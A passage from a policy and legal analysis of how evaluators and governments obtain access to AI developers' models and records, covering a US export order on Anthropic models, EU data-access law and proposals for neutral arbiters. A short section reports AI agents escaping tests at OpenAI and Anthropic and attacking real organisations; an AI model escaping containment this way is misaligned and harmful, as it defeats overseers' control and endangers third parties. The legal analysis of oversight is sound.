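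In *Scoop* (2026), an administration official gave Axios the government's reasons. Another company had said it could get around Mythos's safeguards, and the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the evidence, writing that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the problem only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other companies' public models could also find. Anthropic added that nobody could yet make safeguards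 impossible to bypass, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

The government had a good reason not to publish a method of bypassing the safeguards, since criminals could use it. That reason didn't justify withholding the details from Anthropic, which needed them to fix the problem. A neutral expert could have checked Anthropic's main factual claim within days by trying the same task on several models to see whether Fable added anything. If it did not, withdrawing Fable would have made little difference to attackers, who could have used another model.

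The legal basis was doubtful as well. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown considered it novel to treat a model itself, and remote access to it, as subject to export control.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce might argue that foreign users could copy a model by distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

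Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what tests Commerce had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what it would take to lift the restriction and who would decide. The executive order specifies who decides ordinary licensing disputes, but this was not one.

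On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The company makes litigation software for lawyers, according to its chief executive's *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026) in a later case. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, one of the few arguments the export statute allows.

Commerce began to relax the order three days later. It let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos, as well as a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Lutnick's stated reason was that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted by Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Fable stayed unavailable. Miller (2026) reported on 30 June in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce had lifted the limits on both models after a review. Anthropic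 restored access to both on 1 July.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other departments had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but they don't have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement. S&P Global (2026) reports that members asked about a *Wall Street Journal* story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses models.

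If the government did its own tests, it was right not to rely on a warning from another company, which might have commercial reasons to complain. But it has not published them, so outsiders can't judge whether they supported the order. The need for speed explains why Commerce might act before consulting three other departments, but not why those departments couldn't review the decision during the 18 days the order lasted.

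### A voluntary framework that outsiders can't read

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Developers could give officials access up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

OpenAI's next release made the reviews look less voluntary. On 26 June it introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI complied, but RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration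 had approved a general release.

Critics on both left and right concluded that the United States now had a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the events had confirmed an earlier warning about such a system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that officials could use it to reward friends and punish enemies, for instance by giving one political party early access to a new model and denying it to the other. Critics were more suspicious because the administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since the company tried to limit military uses of its models.

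The Center accepted that another administration might have done the same, and did not claim that the June order was necessarily wrong. It wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe releases, if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The administration's best defence is that the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement and that OpenAI agreed to the delay. Kessler weakened that defence in July. When asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will find it hard to refuse a request.

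The administration finished a framework for the reviews around the end of July. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials would show the details only to participating companies. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text and the legal authority behind it, and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's view that officials were choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress.

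The government refused on 30 October to release any of the records it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), there were 30 records with 60 pages between them:

- the framework itself, seven pages long, withheld partly on national security grounds
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, withheld as confidential legal advice and internal discussion
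- 28 messages identifying trusted partners, withheld partly because the names came from AI companies' confidential customer lists

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the tests for dangerous abilities could help a developer train its model to pass them. But a company can't follow rules it hasn't seen. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. The government could probably separate the threshold from the tests easily in a seven-page document.

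A judge in a records case can review classified documents in private, though judges usually defer to officials on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's reasons by early November.

The secrecy also affects evaluators. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If a developer told a British evaluator that the framework forbade access, the evaluator could not check. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the framework played any part in Anthropic's decision not to submit its latest model to a British institute in September.

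### How criminal courts handle classified evidence

In a criminal trial, the government is less free to keep information secret because doing so can put its own case at risk. A defendant may need classified documents to answer the charges, and prosecutors may fear that using them in court would expose spies or military plans. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets out procedures for judges to handle this conflict.

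Courts usually require defence lawyers to pass a background check before they see classified material. A security officer from the Justice Department, who is separate from the prosecution team, arranges the checks and the secure rooms. The lawyers may see documents they can't show or describe to their own client. The arrangement is uncomfortable, but it means somebody on the defendant's side has read the documents.

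Prosecutors can ask the judge to let them hand over a summary of a classified document instead of the original, or admit the facts the document would tend to prove. They may explain their reasons to the judge alone, so the defence cannot respond. If the defendant wants to use classified evidence at trial, the judge first holds a hearing on whether it is relevant and admissible. The government can then offer a substitute, which the judge may accept only if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

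If no substitute is good enough, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure, but the judge will then normally dismiss the charges. The judge can instead choose a smaller sanction, such as dropping some of the charges, deciding a disputed fact against the government or excluding a witness's testimony.

Judges do use this power. Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, faced charges of lying to investigators about the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sent weapons and money to Nicaraguan rebels. The judge ruled that Fernandez needed classified information for his defence, but the Attorney General would not allow its release. The judge therefore dismissed the case in 1989, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal the next year.

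The Act doesn't apply to civil lawsuits, in which the government can claim a state secrets privilege and have evidence excluded. The person suing must then proceed without it and may lose as a result. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of a military aircraft asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said the aircraft had been testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court accepted the claim of privilege without reading the report.

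Decades later, after the report had become public, the families found that it described failures of maintenance and training but gave no details of the secret equipment. They accused the government of deceiving the court. An appeals court rejected the accusation in 2005, partly because the Air Force might also have wanted to protect information about how the aircraft worked. The families had still gone half a century without the report, which was short enough for a judge to read in an afternoon.

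### What would help to test a developer's claim

An AI developer's security objection is often as general as the Air Force's was. Export licensing requires applicants to describe the item, the recipient and the intended use, and a developer that refused access could do the same. It would say that a named evaluator could not safely run a particular test on a particular machine, rather than just "our weights are sensitive". A technical expert could then look for ways to make the test safer.

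BIS can also attach conditions to a licence instead of refusing it. Lutnick's letter of 26 June similarly let named organisations use Mythos once he was satisfied with the safeguards. If a developer is worried about who will see the material, it should have to explain why a shorter list of people, a supervised room or secure hardware would not be enough.

It would also help to ask what an attacker could already get elsewhere, as Anthropic did when it compared Fable with other public models. A developer should have to meet the same standard when it withholds something. For example, an expert who had read the passages Anthropic removed from METR's report could compare them with published papers and tell METR which passages contained nothing new.

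Fixed deadlines would prevent a developer from winning by delay, particularly if silence counted as agreement. The deadlines in Executive Order 12981 are too long for testing before a release, because the first two stages take up to 39 days and even the more generous developers have given evaluators only about 20 working days with an unreleased model. A dispute between one developer and one evaluator needs a second opinion from someone with no stake in the outcome, but it doesn't need four departments and three levels of appeal.

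The rules for classified evidence offer the requester more than export licensing does, because one vetted person on the requester's side could read the material and challenge the developer's description of it, even if colleagues could not see it. Someone other than the developer would have to do the vetting, as with the proposed safe harbour for researchers. Government security clearances would be a poor substitute because they can take months and are generally open only to citizens, which would rule out most foreign evaluators.

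The test for substitutes is also useful. METR's report on Anthropic would pass if readers could judge its conclusions about as well as if they had seen the evidence. By METR's own account, the published version would probably fail. Anthropic could then have offered a fuller summary, or ranges in place of exact figures.

A developer that still refused would need to face a penalty, as the government did in the Fernandez case. If the developer withholds the evidence for its own claim that a model is safe, an auditor can treat the claim as unproven. That penalty won't work when the requester is looking for harm that the developer has never denied, because there is no claim to treat as unproven.

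## European law that gives researchers a decision-maker

In Europe, a researcher can get a company's internal data without a contract or a lawsuit. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, a national regulator can order a very large platform or search engine to share data with a researcher. A company that objects has to persuade the regulator. Lawmakers had social networks and ordinary search engines in mind, but in August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services covered.

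### From application to data

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that applies the DSA there. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base decides on researchers' applications. For many of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply to the deciding coordinator directly or through the coordinator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and passes the application on.

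Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets the conditions applicants must meet. They must belong to a research organisation, which excludes most freelance journalists and hobbyists. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they need all the data they request and can keep it secure. They must promise to publish their results free of charge. Their research must either help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public security or children, or test what the platform does about those risks.

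If the coordinator approves, it gives the applicants vetted researcher status for that one project and sends the platform a "reasoned request", which the platform must comply with. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, in force since 29 October 2025, adds detailed rules and most of the deadlines.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
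| Ask for a change to the request | Platform | 15 days after receiving it |
| Rule on the change | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days after the ruling |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days after the platform asks |
| Finish the mediation | Coordinator and platform | 40 working days at most |

If everyone uses all the time allowed, the process takes about 33 weeks. The researcher may wait longer for the data, because the coordinator sets a separate date for handing it over. The process is still much shorter than the 20 months the publishers needed to get OpenAI's logs, but it is too slow for testing a model before its release.

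The longest stage also has the weakest deadline. A coordinator that needs more than 80 working days only has to explain the delay and set a new date. In American export licensing, a department that misses its deadline is treated as having no objection, but researchers get no similar benefit when a coordinator is late.

### What a platform can object to

A platform can ask for a change to an access request only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give access, or other data that would be "appropriate and sufficient" for the research.

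The coordinator then considers whether the platform has backed up its claim, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the planned safeguards would prevent it. According to the regulation's introduction, commercial considerations are a reason to change how the researcher gets access, for example by adding security measures, rather than an automatic reason to refuse.

Suppose a researcher asks for ChatGPT's answers to questions about vaccines, together with the scores it used to choose its sources. OpenAI might object that the scores would show competitors how its search system works. The company would then have to offer an alternative, such as the order of the sources without the scores, or access to the scores in a secure workspace. The coordinator would decide whether that was enough to answer the researcher's question.

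Article 40 has the best procedure so far for narrowing a dispute. The company, which knows what else it has, must suggest an alternative to any item it refuses to provide. Under most private contracts, a developer can refuse without suggesting one, and the evaluator may not know enough about the developer's systems to do so itself. As in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must also make its case for secrecy to a public authority.

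The regulation also helps researchers find out what to ask for. Platforms must publish a catalogue of the data they hold and suggest how to share it securely. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers can ask for data that isn't in it. With a similar list, the publishers suing OpenAI might have argued less with the company about which tools it had for searching its data.

The coordinator decides how the researcher will access the data. It can order the platform to send a copy, or require the researcher to work in a secure environment run by the platform or someone else. Whoever runs the environment must keep a record of who used it and provide enough computing power for the research. The platform can't ban standard analytical tools or add its own rules on storing and deleting data unless the coordinator included those limits in the request. The coordinator can take advice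 from independent experts, who must declare that they have no ties to either side.

Users are better protected than in an American lawsuit, where the official list of factors omits their interests. The coordinator must consider those interests and may consult the data protection authority. Researchers who want personal data need a legal basis for using it and must show that they have assessed the risks. Under the regulation, a platform also has a legal obligation to process personal data when a request requires it, so it can't refuse simply by saying that privacy law forbids it to cooperate.

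### An extra chance for the platform

Researchers have fewer rights in the procedure than platforms do. The coordinator has to tell the researcher that the platform wants a change, and may ask for more information, but the regulation doesn't guarantee the researcher a chance to answer the platform's arguments. Only the platform can ask for mediation, and the researcher can take part only if the coordinator invites them.

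The coordinator may decline to mediate, but if it agrees, the platform pays for the mediation. If mediation fails, the coordinator's ruling remains valid. The regulation does not expressly state whether the platform can withhold the data during mediation. A platform could argue that it can, because the regulation makes the ruling the basis for "further steps in the process" after mediation fails.

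Mediation is a sensible idea, but it comes too late. The coordinator has already heard the platform's objection and ruled on it, so 13 more weeks of talks mostly benefit the side that lost. The talks would be more useful before the ruling, with the researcher taking part, because only the researcher can say whether less data would be enough.

Either side can also go to court. Matheson, an Irish law firm, advises that if a platform thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all, it may have to challenge the request under Irish broadcasting law, within a tight time limit. A researcher whose application fails must be given reasons, but the regulation creates no appeal, so the researcher's options depend on the law of the coordinator's country.

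### Nearly 50 requests and no data

In May 2026, almost seven months after the rules took effect, Commission official Victor Alamercery said that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and that none had yet obtained access. Alamercery thought the process was improving as guidance developed (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

Some researchers had received decisions by then. In March, one team described its rejected application and the mistakes it had made in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), hoping to save others from wasting time. The delegated regulation requires coordinators to publish an overview of each request they send to a platform, but not of the applications they refuse, so for now later applicants have to rely on rejected researchers to share what they learned.

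AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, made one of the first requests in October 2025. It asked for Google's data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the AI-written summary at the top of the page. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (September 2026) that the group was already using vetted access for this investigation. However, the announcement they link to describes only the request, so it is unclear whether Google has provided any data.

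Many of the applications in the May figures had probably not reached a platform, since a coordinator has 16 weeks to decide on each, so the figures don't show that platforms are blocking requests. The early delays seem to come mainly from the regulators. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes a test in 2024, before the detailed rules existed, in which researchers sent 27 requests across all EU member states. The researchers did not get meaningful data, and authorities repeatedly delayed the process. One authority claimed that it could not accept requests written in a foreign language.

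The new rules set a common timetable, but the work is still unevenly divided among regulators. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, encourages EU-based researchers to apply through their home coordinator because it expects so many applications. That may save it some work, but it still has to make the final decision on requests for data from every platform based in Ireland. It accepts documents only in English or Irish. A researcher in Warsaw may therefore depend on the Polish coordinator to make a good first assessment and on the Irish regulator to find time for the case.

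Platforms and researchers also disagree about how specific a data request must be. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, companies fear "fishing expeditions", while researchers fear having to describe data so precisely that they can't discover unfamiliar risks. Both concerns are reasonable. A coordinator could first approve a small sample and let the researcher use it to justify a larger request, although each round would add weeks or months.

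### The fine on X and a lawsuit in Berlin

Article 40 has led to a penalty over access to data that is already public on a platform, such as posts anyone can read. Researchers who meet most of the same conditions, including those at non-profits, have a right to this data and ask the platform for it directly, without going through a coordinator.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, its first fine under that law. On researcher access, the Commission found that X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect public data themselves, and that X put unnecessary obstacles in the way of those who applied for it. The other two breaches concerned X's blue ticks, which misled users about whose identity X had checked, and its archive of advertisements. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

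The fine shows that a platform risks a penalty if it ignores Article 40, but the Commission took two years to impose it after opening its investigation. A dispute over internal data would raise harder questions about secrecy and could take longer. The coordinator that orders access can't impose such a fine, because only the Commission enforces the DSA's special duties for the largest services. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its yearly worldwide sales.

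A lawsuit can be quicker. Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin, sued X for public data before the German election of February 2025. That month, a Berlin court ordered X to provide access. In May the court decided that the case had not been urgent enough for an emergency order, though it accepted that researchers could bring such claims in Germany. A researcher studying an election can therefore win a ruling in time, but should sue as soon as the platform refuses.

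### ChatGPT joins the list

The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine". The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, including data access. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot on the list, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. Applications for its data will probably go to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European company.

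It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Many conversations involve no web search, and the DSA has no separate category for AI services. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission listed Snapchat for its social network and not its private messages, which suggests ordinary chat might not be covered. But OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems" as well as from search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. The same model writes answers with and without web search, so it would be hard to study one kind without learning about the other.

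The right to public data will be of little use for research on chatbots, because hardly any of ChatGPT's output appears on public pages. Researchers can enter their own prompts, as any customer can, but they will need vetted access to its logs to study its responses to other people.

The Commission's examples of data that researchers might request include users' interactions, tests of new features and records of how a company moderates content. The examples don't include training data or model weights, but the list is not exhaustive. A researcher could request weights, but OpenAI would have a strong security objection, and the researcher would have to show that logs or supervised tests would not be enough to answer the question. A request for training data would be easier to justify, for instance in a study of why a chatbot favours certain news sources.

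The DSA's purpose also limits which research qualifies. A study of election misinformation or teenagers' mental health clearly does, but a study of whether an unreleased model might resist human control would be hard to connect to the risks of a search engine, even though it might matter more. A powerful model with few European users falls outside Article 40.

### What the Commission can demand under the AI Act

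The EU's AI Act covers AI models themselves, but gives the right of access to the Commission. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for the technical documents the developer must keep under the Act, and for any further information needed to check compliance. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

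If documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, including its source code and weights. It can appoint independent experts to do this, including members of the panel. These experts could see far more than METR saw at Anthropic, and the developer could not choose them or limit their questions. But evaluators who depend on developers for money or access might fail the Act's test of independence, which could exclude some of the people who know the models best.

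Article 78 requires the Commission and anyone working for it to protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code. They can request only data that is strictly necessary, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. These rules protect a developer against leaks more firmly than most confidentiality agreements do, but the public may learn little as a result. A researcher could request the Commission's records under the EU's general law on access to documents, but that law has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations.

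The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is higher, for refusing access, ignoring a formal request or giving misleading information. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Court of Justice can later review the Commission's decision and cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

None of this gives independent researchers a right of their own. The Act lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain to the Commission about the developer, but it has no equivalent of the vetted researcher. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. An evaluator who thinks the access is inadequate can tell the Commission,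 but can't demand a ruling.

The EU could fill this gap by extending Article 40's procedure to the developers of the most capable models, with shorter deadlines. It could consider this as part of its evaluation of how the law is working, for which the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* invites evidence.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape from a test?

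The Commission gained its powers to enforce these rules in August 2026, just after the agents' escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic. It has sent both companies written questions. A misleading reply can lead to a fine by itself if the questions were a formal request under Article 91, but might not if they were an informal letter.

Lawyers who doubt that the Act covers these incidents can point to two exemptions in Article 2. The first covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, which hardly describes a model a company intends to sell. The second covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which fits a test of an unreleased model much better.

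The second exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks out of a simulation is not taking part in such a trial. This weakens the argument that the companies lose the exemption because the agents attacked real organisations.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would mean very little if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, though they don't bind the courts.

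The exemption probably protects a developer from a fine just for running a risky test on an unreleased model. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the test records once the developer sells the model, because the Commission can then check whether the developer assessed the model's risks properly, and an escape during testing is some of the best evidence of those risks. If the developer never releases the model, the Commission's claim to the records is much less certain.

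## Proposals for a neutral arbiter compared

Article 40 gives European researchers a decision-maker to rule on refused access requests, but only for large platforms and search engines. Kalkar and colleagues have published the most complete proposal for one that covers AI more generally. Under their proposal, an "arbitration authority" would make a final, legally binding ruling when a company and an independent verification organization (IVO) disagreed about access. No American state has created such a body, although several passed laws on IVOs or auditors in 2026.

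### From a plan to a binding ruling

The process would begin before any testing:

1. The IVO writes a plan. It states the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed. It also sets out where, how and for how long the IVO would have access.
2. An oversight body, which also decides who qualifies as an IVO, checks that the access is proportionate to the question and the risk. It or a contractor vets the IVO's staff and security.
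3. The company provides the material, or objects and proposes an alternative.
4. The IVO judges whether it has enough reliable evidence. If it needs more, it records the request, the reasons and the effect on the assessment.
5. If the two still disagree, the arbitration authority decides whether the company must comply or whether its alternative is good enough.
6. If evidence is still missing, the IVO reports what it could not assess. "Insufficient evidence" counts as a valid result, so a company can't pass by withholding records.

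A written plan makes it harder for an IVO to make broad requests in the hope of finding something, and it gives the arbitration authority a basis for judging each request. But the IVO has to write the plan before seeing the company's records, so some of the most important requests will come later. Step 4 allows these later requests as long as the IVO explains what changed.

The last step would help even if the authority were slow or the company defied it, because a company that wants a good result has a reason to hand over the evidence. Companies that don't care about the result would need a stronger incentive, but Kalkar and colleagues don't specify a penalty for ignoring a ruling. They also don't say who would appoint the authority's members or how quickly it would have to decide.

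Another gap is how much weight the authority should give the oversight body's decision. By the time a dispute reaches the authority, the oversight body has already approved the access as proportionate. If the authority defers to that approval, the company's objections get little consideration. If it reviews proportionality from scratch, the earlier check may have added weeks for little benefit. The oversight body could avoid this by rejecting only clearly excessive plans and leaving borderline cases to the authority.

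The proposal goes further than most in requiring developers to help IVOs assess products built on their models. If a school uses an AI tutor that runs on another company's model, for example, the IVO assessing the tutor might need records that neither the school nor the tutor's maker holds. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require the model's developer to share them. Independent researchers would get no such right, because the authority would hear only disputes between IVOs and companies.

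### Disputes over findings, and who reads them

A different body would handle disagreements about an IVO's conclusions. The company could first fix the problem and have the IVO retest, or give reasons for rejecting the finding. A "skilled IVO panel" of one or more IVOs not involved in the original work would then give a technical opinion. Anything still unresolved would stay on the record. The idea comes from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can make a financial firm pay for an independent expert's review.

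It makes sense to separate the two kinds of dispute. Deciding whether an evaluator needs a training log partly involves judging secrecy and risk, while another scientist is the best person to check whether a test was sound. The two will sometimes overlap. For example, a company might dispute a finding because the IVO did not consider a file that the company had refused to provide. The panel should give that argument little weight.

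Kalkar and colleagues would also divide the results among different readers:

| Reader | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The assessed company and the oversight body | The full report, including confidential material |
| A regulator or court, if the company has to correct something | The full report and record, under the same security rules |
| The arbitration authority or skilled panel | The parts that bear on the dispute |
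| A business using another company's model | Findings about its own system, without the developer's secrets |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous patterns from many assessments |
| The public | A statement of what the IVO assessed, the overall result and its limits, plus the anonymous patterns |

This proposal would solve part of the problem METR had with Anthropic's redactions, because a public-interest body would hold the evidence behind the conclusions. Ordinary readers might be worse off, since the proposal guarantees them only a structured statement, whereas METR published a long report with gaps. Kalkar and colleagues accept that nobody has worked out how much protection confidential information needs in these assessments, and they leave the question to further research.

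### Paying for the assessors

Kalkar and colleagues compare evaluators chosen and paid by developers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get a top rating from one could try another.

An alternative proposal is a compulsory fund, into which companies would pay fees on a sliding scale. A separately governed administrator within the oversight body would choose the IVO. The company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick its own. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Some of the money would go into a reserve for retesting and for the skilled panel, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto spending from it.

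There are good precedents for making companies pay for an arbiter they don't choose. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. Public companies must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of their auditors.

All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluation organisations would gain a guaranteed income from the fund. This is a reason to scrutinise how much assessment the authors want the law to require. It doesn't weaken the case for separating who pays evaluators from who chooses them, which would also stop evaluators from competing for work by asking for less access.

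### What the laws and bills do about a refusal

American legislators have given much more thought to who may assess a developer than to what happens when the developer says no.

| Measure | Status | Must a developer have an assessor? | If it refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | No | No penalty |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026; pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031 | No | The IVO can decline to verify the model |
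| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Yes, if it is large | The Attorney General might be able to seek a penalty |
| Federal FRONTIER bill | Introduced on 23 July 2026; in committee in early September | Yes, if it is large | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Yes, if it is large | The FRONTIER bill has taken over this part of the draft |

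California's law mainly requires a state agency to develop, by January 2028, the criteria for becoming an IVO. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate. They do have one small incentive to cooperate. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. A developer that withheld too much for the audit to be completed would lose that advantage.

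Connecticut uses a similar incentive. The General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state approve up to five IVOs for its pilot. A company whose model passes can use the verification as evidence when a private party sues it for personal injury or property damage, if the verification covered the relevant risk. The company can't use the verification against the state's Attorney General, and it loses the benefit if it materially misrepresented information to the IVO.

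That rule would catch a company that hid a record and claimed to have disclosed everything. If a company openly refused to disclose a record, the IVO would have to decide whether it could still verify the model. The IVO has some reason to be strict, because the state can withdraw its approval if the IVO's process is ineffective or misleading. But the company can leave the pilot, so this approach will work best for companies that expect lawsuits and have little to hide.

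The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is compulsory. Like the earlier text, the final version doesn't name anyone to decide what the auditor needs. The auditor has to describe the information it reviewed but has no explicit duty to list what the developer refused to provide.

Auditors can't easily appeal to professional custom. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. But Kalkar and colleagues find that AI evaluation has no settled ones yet, so an auditor and a developer could cite different respectable practices.

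### The federal bill's stronger access clause

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the strongest language on access. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an IVO to continuously assess whether their precautions were adequate.

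The bill would require a very large developer to give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Any security rules the developer imposed would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer that let an IVO read a dataset on paper but not analyse it would have trouble meeting that test. The Illinois law has no similar limit on security rules. The bill would also require the IVO to describe in its report any important restriction on its access. The report would go to the government and the developer at the same time.

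A company that refused could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A company that only just counted as very large would be spending about $9 million a day on AI, so it would notice the fine but could afford it. For the yearly audits, the Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which would help the auditor more than a fine because it could force the company to hand over the missing document.

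The access clauses provide no quick way to settle a disagreement. The federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, would have to sue over a developer's refusal, and a judge would then decide what was reasonably necessary. Prosecutors are unlikely to sue over one disputed file, and a developer with a fair objection would have to risk a daily fine to get it heard.

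Congress might be able to fix this without redesigning the bill. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and any other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the system. Those rules could create a neutral panel for access disputes and set a deadline for resolving them. Putting the panel in the Act itself would be safer, since a developer might challenge the Under Secretary's authority to create one.

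An IVO would have a strong reason to insist on seeing the evidence. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. To protect themselves, IVOs might also ask for more evidence than they need, which is another reason to have someone neutral check their requests.

The bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a much broader discussion draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have the director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the IVOs. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the FRONTIER bill supplies the text for one part of the draft.

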